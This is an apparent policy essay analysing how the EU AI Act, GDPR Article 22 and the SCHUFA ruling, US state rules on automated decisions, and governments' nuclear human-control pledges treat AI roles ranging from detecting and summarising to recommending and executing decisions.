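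### Where preparation ends

In the Commission's example of a visa office, software can scan each file, convert it to text, put items into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and mark exact duplicates without losing the procedural exemption. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by merit, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or suggests what the official should do next. The Commission reasons that such a label or score is a value judgement, which is likely to affect the assessment more broadly.

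A preparatory task must take place before the assessment begins, whereas a narrow procedural task may take place during it. The output of a preparatory task must also be general. For example, software may point a benefits officer to the relevant law and internal guidance, because neither evaluates the claim. If the software is meant to produce "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", the Commission regards its role as decisive and the exemption no longer applies.

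Search tools are hard to classify under this scheme. Recital 53 lists searching as preparatory, and a search for all reports from last Tuesday involves no judgement. But many search tools sort results by estimated relevance, which is much like labelling documents as more or less useful. The Commission's warning about ranking appears under the procedural exemption, so a provider whose ranked search tool fails that exemption could still claim the preparatory one. The best argument against that claim is that preparatory work must have a "very low" impact on the assessment. A ranking that determines which ten of 500 reports an analyst reads would probably not meet that condition.

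The other two exemptions cover software used after a person has finished the work. The exemption for improving completed work allows software to flag an error or a contradiction, but not to propose a substantially different result. The exemption for detecting patterns allows software to compare a completed assessment with earlier ones, but before the comparison can affect the outcome, a person must carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that re-examines what the first assessor considered.

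This sequence could suit targeting, where an analyst could finish a target file before software checks it against a list of protected buildings. It suits nuclear warning less well, because the minutes between the human assessment and the order may be too few for a comprehensive second look.

### Linked systems

A provider could try to avoid the test by splitting one product into four modules. The first translates documents, the second sorts them, the third extracts dates and names, and the fourth turns the results into a score. The provider might then claim exemptions for the first three.

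The Commission uses whole-system assessment, judging linked AI components by their joint effect on a decision. If their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the components count as one system, and the exemptions for single modules no longer apply. The Commission also applies this to agentic AI, in which programs carry out linked actions towards a goal. A component can keep its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

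The Maven Smart System replaced separate systems that people linked by hand. Maven would clearly count as one system under the Commission's approach. The older arrangement is less clear, because the draft's paragraphs on linked systems do not address human hand-offs. But the Commission holds that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it would be odd if a person copying coordinates from one screen to another were enough to make the systems separate.

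Read literally, the rule on linked systems could leave the preparatory exemption with almost no effect, because almost all preparatory work feeds into something that influences a decision. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether a person or another AI system receives the output. An index that helps an official find documents would stay exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it supplied documents to a model that recommends refusing a visa. This reading fits the Commission's examples, though the draft does not state it.

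The rule's legal basis is also weak. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets "any" of the four conditions and makes no exception for components of a larger system. The Commission derives the rule from the combined purpose of the parts, and a court might disagree. A rule for reserved decisions should therefore state in its binding text that the system is assessed as a whole.

### The six roles under the influence test

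The table applies the test by analogy, as if launching a nuclear weapon and choosing a human target were Annex III uses and the Commission's draft were law.

| Role | Material influence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Probably | An alert picks out some signals and drops the rest, which is more than changing the format of data |
| Summarising | Unclear | Text processing can be preparatory, but a summary leaves things out |
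| Assessing | Yes | It evaluates the case; if it evaluates a person, the profiling rule also applies |
| Generating options | Probably | Options drawn up for one case are close to suggested next steps |
| Recommending | Yes | The Commission says that a specific recommendation is not preparatory |
| Executing | Probably not | The person has already decided, and the software puts the decision into another form |

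The influence test is much stricter than a rule that a human must give the final order, which covers none of these roles. When the officer approves 50 software-nominated targets with one click, Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover the nominating software, but the influence test would, because the software evaluated everything in the video and put forward those targets. The test would still cover the software if the officer spent an hour on each target, although the extra time would matter a great deal in judging whether the oversight was adequate.

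Summarising is the hardest role to classify. Recital 53 and the draft's explanation of the four exemptions do not mention it. The recital may treat translation as harmless because a translation is supposed to keep everything in the original. A summary has to leave things out, and choosing what to omit comes close to sorting material by usefulness. On the Commission's narrow reading, a summary of one person's file or one suspected attack should count as influence. A provider would answer that summarising is just text processing, which the recital expressly allows.

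An influence test may exempt software that only executes a decision, even though most rules on autonomous weapons start from execution. The Commission's examples of exempt improvements include software that converts content approved by a person into another format, which is arguably what software does when it composes an authenticated launch message after a president's decision. Such software cannot influence a decision that has already been made, but it could send the wrong message. An influence test would therefore have to be paired with a separate rule on execution.

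### Providers classify their own systems

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It has a strong reason to decide that it is, because an exemption frees both the provider and the organisations that use the system from the high-risk obligations.

The Commission points to several safeguards. Before releasing the system, the provider must document the system's purpose, the exemption it relies on and why it applies, including why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask for the written assessment at any time. They can carry out their own evaluation under Article 80, order the provider to comply and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the registration requirement but kept it.

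This arrangement seems reasonable for visa software, because a false claim of exemption leaves a written record that an outside authority can read. Both safeguards would be hard to apply to nuclear or targeting software. The armed forces might develop the system, use it and decide for themselves whether it was exempt. They would be unlikely to list it in a public database, so a rival government would be asked to trust a self-assessment it could not see.

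### Intended purpose and actual use

Classification depends on the provider's intended use for the system, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. So a company could sell a tool for "document search" and leave its customers to use it for deciding cases.

According to the European Commission, forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not exclude them from a system's purpose if the company's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its purpose. This matters for general-purpose language models because they can summarise a target file as well as a recipe. A customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

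Growing reliance is harder to deal with. An intelligence office might buy a search tool to supplement its analysts' reading and find, two years later, that they read only what the tool returns. The tool now has far more influence on decisions, but its purpose has not obviously changed, because the provider's sales materials are the same and the office still uses it for search. An authority could re-examine the classification, but it would first need a reason to look. A rule for reserved decisions could deal with this by requiring a new classification at fixed intervals, based on how people actually use the system.

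### Early filters and late advice

According to the Commission, whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the decision-making process and its "proximity to the final human decision". Role is a sensible criterion, but proximity can be a misleading one.

Suppose an intelligence office receives 1,000 reports overnight. A filter passes 20 of them to the commander's staff, and a second program ranks those 20. The ranking comes right before the decision, but the commander can still read all 20 reports. The filter works several steps earlier and removes 98 percent of the material. If it drops the only report that a barracks has become a school, the commander will not see that report. The filter therefore does more to shape the decision, even though the ranking is closer to it. Missile detection is similar. It is about as far from the president as software can be, but if it misses a launch,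 nobody calls the president.

The Commission's other criteria should rule out an exemption for the filter. Hiding documents rules out the procedural exemption, and it would be hard to argue that a program that discards 980 reports has a very low impact. A whole-system assessment would also consider the filter and the ranking program together. But a provider seeking an exemption would quote the word "proximity", and a regulator would have to explain why proximity matters less than the other criteria. A drafter who borrows this test would do better to replace proximity with whether a person later in the process can recover what the software removed.

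### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July amendment moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amending regulation gives the main reasons as late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

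A system whose model is already on the market by the Act's cut-off date can stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly. According to the Commission's draft, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A similar grace period in a rule on reserved decisions would exempt, possibly for decades, the warning and targeting software that armed forces already use.

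The guidelines may also change. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. In September, the Commission still called the text a draft on its help pages. The Commission can also change the four exemptions without a new Act, if it has concrete and reliable evidence and does not lower the overall level of protection. For now, authorities can enforce the crime-prediction ban, which uses the word "solely", but they have not had to apply the material-influence test to a real system.

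## When does the law treat a score as the decision itself?

The AI Act classifies software by its intended purpose, before anyone uses it. The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, has a rule that applies only to automated decisions that affect a particular person. In 2023, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as the decision in a case about a refused loan, even though the company that calculated the score had not refused the loan.

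### What "solely" leaves out

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a ban, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

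If a bank's computer refuses a loan by itself, Article 22 applies. If a clerk reads the computer's refusal and signs it, the bank can argue that a person decided. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. These requirements leave open the case of a clerk who has that authority and opens every file, but follows the score almost every time.

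Britain has since added a similar idea to its version of the GDPR. The test is whether there is "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying it must consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. This makes a token approval harder to defend, but someone still has to find out what the reviewer did.

### How a credit score became a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

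The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court held that producing a credit score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the score played a "determining role" in whether banks granted a loan. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it seriously affects the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

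Whether Article 22 covers the case depends on whether the word "solely" applies to the bank's refusal or to SCHUFA's score. If it applies to the refusal, a clerk's involvement might take the case outside Article 22. If it applies to the score, the clerk's involvement is only evidence of how closely the bank follows the score.

The Court's main practical reason was that a narrower reading of "decision" would leave a gap. If scoring were merely "preparatory", SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The AI Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but in this case the Court did not treat the label "preparatory" as decisive.

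The ruling therefore moves the legal decision one step upstream, to a different organisation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling attracted so much attention because Article 22 now applies to the service provider that generates a score for someone else to use.

The GDPR does not cover national security, but its reasoning also applies to targeting. If officers checked each man whom the Lavender system marked as a militant for 20 seconds and approved nearly all of them as targets, the marking would still be the decision, and the unit running Lavender would be responsible for it.

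The Court's finding also concerned only low scores, so it did not need to find that a high score guaranteed a loan. Software can therefore play a determining role by ruling people out, even if humans choose freely among those who remain.

### A decision that depends on someone else's conduct

Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody below a cut-off, and the other reads each applicant's file and often lends to people with low scores. On the Court's reasoning, SCHUFA has made a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. This is awkward because its software did the same thing in both cases, and SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

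The judgment also gives little guidance on how to prove strong reliance. The Court accepted that the banks relied strongly on the score because the Wiesbaden court had described the case that way (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score provider in a later case could dispute such reliance, and someone would then need the banks' records to see how often they had departed from the score.

It is unclear how far up a longer chain the Court's reasoning applies. The case involved only the applicant, the scorer and the lender, so the Court did not have to decide. If a data broker's fraud flag nearly always produces a low score, and a low score nearly always produces a refusal, the flag arguably plays a determining role too.

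According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law authorises this kind of scoring. In February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Together, the two rulings can require an upstream scorer to explain its scoring to someone it never dealt with.

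Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments dated 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still had to negotiate with Parliament. Because the proposal mainly concerned when automated decisions are allowed, the Court's view that a score can be a decision would probably still hold if it passed.

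### Lower thresholds

Several American rules apply even when the software does not act alone. They differ in how heavily a person must rely on it.

New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in 2023 (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024), covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

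California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover software that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. Software does this when a business uses its output "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The US federal government's test is in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Agencies must take extra precautions with AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The wording is "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one.

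Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, which included being *capable* of altering the outcome. Colorado replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, software "materially influences" a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome. Applying this test requires knowing what happened in a particular decision, whereas the 2024 test could be applied to a system before anyone used it.

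The table orders these tests by how much reliance they require, from the narrowest rule to the widest. The last column applies each test to a hiring score that has the same weight as an interviewer's grade, assuming that every rule covers the employer.

| Rule | Operative phrase | Is the equally weighted score covered? |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules | Output used "without human involvement" | No, if a qualified person reviews both and can change the result |
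| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | "Based solely on automated processing", including a score on which a third party "draws strongly" | Probably not |
| Local Law 144 | "Substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | No, because it does not outweigh the interview |
| M-25-21 | "A principal basis" | Arguably |
| Colorado's 2026 law | "Non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome | Yes |

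The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants Colorado's rules narrowed, considers the state's definitions broader than California's and the GDPR's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, writes that California and Colorado have "vastly different thresholds", although both sets of rules start to apply on the same day. A company could therefore use the same hiring software in both states and be regulated only in Colorado.

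New York's test produces odd results, although it looks the most precise because it compares weights. It covers a score that counts for 30 percent of a decision if seven other criteria count for 10 percent each, but not a score that counts for 50 percent if an interview counts for the other 50.

The weight assigned to a score can also be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose the interviewer gives every candidate between 70 and 75 points out of 100, while the software's scores range from 20 to 95. At equal weights, the interview can change a candidate's total by at most 2.5 points, while the software can change it by up to 37.5. The software would largely determine the ranking, even though the employer could truthfully report that it gave the two equal weight.

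### What happened when employers judged their own reliance

Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether it relies on a tool heavily enough for the law to apply. To study the results, student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it did not "substantially assist" their decisions. An outsider cannot distinguish either group from employers that ignored the law, so a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation. The study's title refers to this problem.

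The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 audit called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. A statement from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Employers in those cases have decided, or are pretending, that the law does not apply to them.

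The Comptroller also criticised the city's handling of complaints, so the wording was not the only problem. But more inspectors would not fully fix enforcement, because they would have to establish how much a manager relied on a score, and often nobody else was watching. The manager can deny having relied on it, perhaps sincerely, and the employer holds whatever records exist.

### Presuming influence until someone disproves it

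The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposes presuming that an output influenced a decision if three conditions are met. First, the output narrowed the options or provided a score, ranking, recommendation or something similar about the person concerned. Second, the decision-maker reviewed the output, or someone used it to screen the information the decision-maker received. Third, the outcome is consistent with the output.

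An inspector can check all three without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the records, which seems right. It also gives companies a reason to have people assess each case before seeing the software's output.

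The Department offered two versions of the test, and the second could exempt more software. Under the first, software is exempt only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it is exempt if it was "not a substantial factor", which could include software that made a real difference but mattered much less than the other evidence. The second version also depends partly on whether the decision-maker had the authority and expertise to decide independently, though an officer with both could still approve a list without reading it.

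Both versions have gaps. Under the first, a company can point out that the decision-maker never viewed the output, but that is also true when a filter deletes a report before the decision-maker sees it. The consistency test may also miss partial influence. Suppose software suggests a $3,000 deposit for a flat, and the landlord, who would otherwise have asked for $1,000, asks for $2,500. The software has affected the deposit, but the landlord can say that he rejected its advice.

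Summaries are largely exempt under the Colorado law, which excludes tools that people use only to condense, sort, translate, draft, pass on or display material that a person will then review in administrative work. But the proposed rules count "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so a summary that calls an applicant unreliable may no longer count as just a summary. Omissions, such as leaving out the applicant's best reference, are harder to catch.

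When Colorado's law applies and the decision goes against the person, the company must describe the software's role in it. Draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the company to describe the role of any human reviewer. The person can ask for a "meaningful human review" by someone who looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". This review is a remedy, and offering it does not take the software outside the law. In California, the rules don't apply if humans are sufficiently involved in the decision, so a business has a reason to overstate their involvement.

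The final Colorado wording was still open when the Department held its hearing on 26 October. An interim draft of 6 October had kept the presumption, and *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the Chamber of Commerce, urged the Department to narrow it. According to Crenshaw, the Department has said it will at first focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

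In targeting, the presumption would cover an officer who approves 50 nominated targets with one click, at least where the targets are people. The software recommended each target, the officer saw the list, and the outcome matched it. The officer could not rebut the presumption with an earlier independent judgment, because nobody knew about these targets until the software found them. Recording a human judgment first works only when there is already a case to judge, such as a file on a suspected militant that an analyst can assess before seeing the software's rating.

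Similarly, in missile warning, an officer can't form a view of a launch until sensors detect it. But the officer could assess the satellite and radar readings before seeing an AI system's estimate of the probability of attack, and the system could log both the assessment and the estimate with the time. This would use some of the few minutes available, but it would leave a record of what the officer thought before seeing the estimate.

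## Which AI roles do promises of human control over nuclear weapons reach?

Neither the EU's influence test nor the American rules on scores apply to nuclear weapons. Governments have instead promised to keep humans in control, usually in a single sentence whose exact wording determines how far upstream the promise applies. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Suppose a president receives an AI system's estimate that an attack is under way, and no officer has checked it. The president still decides, which satisfies the 2024 wording, but the arrangement arguably breaks the 2022 promise.

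### Where AI enters the nuclear chain

The nuclear chain starts with a warning, followed by assessment, a conference and the order. The president may have fewer than ten minutes to decide. Most public evidence on AI in this chain concerns the United States, and the evidence is strongest for the warning stage.

US early-warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, while people interpret the results, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes software that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a faulty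 sensor.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. This software would do some assessing as well as detecting. A peacetime missile test and the first shot of a war can look alike in satellite data. Agahi thinks AI may be effective at spotting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

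There is less evidence of AI use in the president's conference. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help write strike options, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance. In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was focusing its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but was also adding AI to NC3 cybersecurity. None of this shows that AI advises the conference today. But an intelligence brief that AI helped write for a conventional war can also reach the conference, so AI can enter the nuclear decision chain without anyone installing it in NC3.

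After a human has decided to launch, existing software composes the message that carries the order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the decision to a machine.

### The officer who did not pass on a warning

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false and did not report an attack. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

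Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov is presumably the kind of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. But Petrov's job was to assess a warning. He had no authority to use nuclear weapons, and the leaders in Moscow would have made any decision to fire. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with a program that forwarded every confident detection, humans would still have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 wording therefore protects the leader's role in making that decision, but not Petrov's role in assessing the warning.

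The Petrov case shows that a person several steps before the decision can stop a false warning from reaching the people who decide. It doesn't prove that he prevented a war, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning, and Soviet ground radars would have had no missiles to track. Supporters of AI in early warning can also cite the case, because the false alarm began with a system that misread satellite data, and a better detector might not have raised it.

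### What governments have promised

The broadest American promise is in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. In it, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Britain, France and the United States had used almost the same wording that August to promise "human control and involvement" for those actions, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

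Britain's own June 2022 defence AI policy is looser. In it, Britain promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Britain keeps that promise if the prime minister makes the final decision, no matter how much software has shaped the warning.

In October 2024 the Biden administration turned its formula into a prohibition. Its framework on AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to "remove" a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. An already automatic step has no human to remove, so the ban would probably not affect an alarm that goes off when a heat signature passes a threshold, or an AI alarm that replaced it.

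A month later, on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their sentence does not mention informing or executing that decision.

Congress has concentrated on the last steps in launching a nuclear weapon. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on autonomous weapons that launch a nuclear weapon, or select or engage targets for such a launch, without "meaningful human control". The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

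The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, has the widest scope of these texts. It demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including the satellites and the computers that interpret their data, whereas the other texts apply to actions, decisions or weapons. But the resolution doesn't define control or oversight, and it is not legally binding. The paragraph after this demand is much narrower and urges nuclear-armed states to affirm that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

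For each of the six roles, the table shows whether a government would break the commitment if AI did the job and no person checked the result. It includes texts that have lapsed or never passed, because drafters can still borrow their wording.

| Text | Detecting | Summarising | Assessing | Generating options | Recommending | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | If critical | If critical | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Yes |
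| 2022 US, British and French statement | If critical | If critical | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely | Yes |
| October 2024 US framework | If critical and a person does it now | If critical and a person does it now | Very likely, if a person does it now | Very likely, if a person does it now | Very likely, if a person does it now | Yes, if a person does it now |
| Biden–Xi statement | No | No | No | No | No | No, if a human has decided |
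| Defence act for 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill | No | No | No | No | No | Only if the weapon acts without meaningful human control |
| 2025 UN resolution, main demand | Yes | If the tool is part of NC3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Biden–Xi statement does rule out a machine that decides on a launch by itself, but none of the six roles describes such a machine, because they all leave the decision to a human.

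### "Informing", "critical" and "decision to use"

The word "informing" extends the 2022 formula beyond execution, possibly as far upstream as a satellite. In ordinary English, anything that gives the president relevant facts informs the decision, including a radar reading, a translated intercept and a weather report.

The word "critical" limits which AI roles these promises reach, but nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what it means. The Arms Control Association writes that there are no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations. On one reading, an action is critical if the decision could not happen without it. Detection would qualify, because a president can't decide how to respond to a launch that nobody has detected. On another reading, an action is critical if it could change the decision. This covers more actions, including summarizing information,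 since a misleading summary can change a decision that would have been made anyway.

The two readings give different results when several tools do the same job. Suppose five AI systems each summarise the overnight intelligence, and all five leave out a report that the other side is holding an exercise. If "critical" means indispensable, none of them is critical, because the briefing could have gone ahead without any one of them, even though together they kept the most important fact of the night out of it. The European Commission's whole-system assessment would cover the five tools together, but none of the nuclear texts includes such a rule.

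The word "actions" is also hard to apply. A program that discards a radar track as noise has acted, just as one that raises an alarm has, but officers who never see the track won't know to ask whether discarding it was critical.

The 2022 texts are also unclear about where in the process the human has to be. On a strict reading, a person must take part in each critical action, so someone has to check the AI's estimate before it goes up the chain of command. On a loose reading, the general who reads the estimate aloud to the president counts as the human in the loop for the estimate too. If the loose reading is right, the 2022 promise gives little more protection than the Biden–Xi statement. A government short of time has a strong reason to prefer the loose reading, because the software doesn't have to wait for a human to check its estimate.

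"Decision to use" has a clearer central meaning, because a launch order is a recognisable event, but its limits are less clear. The posture review covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it, while the Biden–Xi statement mentions only use. Neither explicitly covers a decision to raise the alert level, although an emergency command aircraft took off during the false alarm of 1980 without any decision on nuclear use. A rival that saw bombers dispersing on an AI system's warning might respond before any president had made a decision.

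### What is left after NSPM-11

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". The October 2024 framework was the companion document to Biden's memorandum, so the most natural reading is that its ban on removing the human was rescinded too. The White House text contains no replacement for the ban and never mentions nuclear weapons.

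Part of the old protection may survive in the new definitions. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of "individuals". A program is not an individual, so a machine that ordered a launch by itself would be hard to reconcile with that definition. AI systems must also be "controllable", meaning that it is possible to monitor them and take corrective action. This standard also applies to upstream systems, but it doesn't require anyone to check a warning before the president hears it.

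The memorandum also called for a classified annex and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, both within 90 days. Either could restore the nuclear ban. A secret ban might restrain American officers, but a rival government couldn't rely on it without seeing it.

The other American texts differ in how binding they are. The posture review records one administration's policy, and no law requires a later administration to keep the sentence. The joint statement with Britain and France is a political promise. The policy in the 2025 defence act is statutory, so only Congress can repeal it, but it describes what AI "should not" do and carries no penalty. The text with the strongest legal force therefore covers only one of the six roles.

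The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* notes that Washington has also not rescinded a US-led declaration on responsible military AI. The declaration doesn't fill the gap, because the final version of November 2023 lacks the "informing and executing" sentence, which the United States dropped after including it in the February version.

### Russia, China and the vote at the United Nations

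In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to match American, British and French declarations that only humans would decide on nuclear use, The News International reported in *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China made such a commitment six months later, but it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France were among the 60 countries that signed a broader statement at a conference in Seoul that September, on human control where AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). China and Russia did not sign, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

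Mexico led the drafting of the UN resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those voting against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

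Their reasons differed, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China reasoned similarly. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored differences in how states manage their systems and what they disclose, and that it missed nuclear risks from AI outside NC3.

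France and Britain voted against a resolution that quotes their own promise. Its preamble notes their policy of keeping humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States made the same promise with them in 2022, but the preamble cites only the narrower Biden–Xi wording for it. The resolution doesn't explain why. The difference may reflect a change in Washington or only the drafters' choice of quotations, so it is not good evidence that the United States has withdrawn the broader promise.

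Some objections came from countries without nuclear weapons. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, Japan said it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that it did not address what is special about human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt supported the resolution but regretted that the drafters had given up so much of its ambition in trying to win over the nuclear powers, who "still elected to turn their back".

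At a conference in early December 2026, 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for keeping those weapons under human control to protect against the risks of AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

### The case for reaching further upstream

If AI Frontiers is right that no government wants to delegate a launch to AI, governments give up almost nothing by promising not to, and the promise changes almost nothing. AI Frontiers argues that the danger is that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make *humans* more likely to choose war. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that preventing a computer from seizing the missiles, as happens in films, does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

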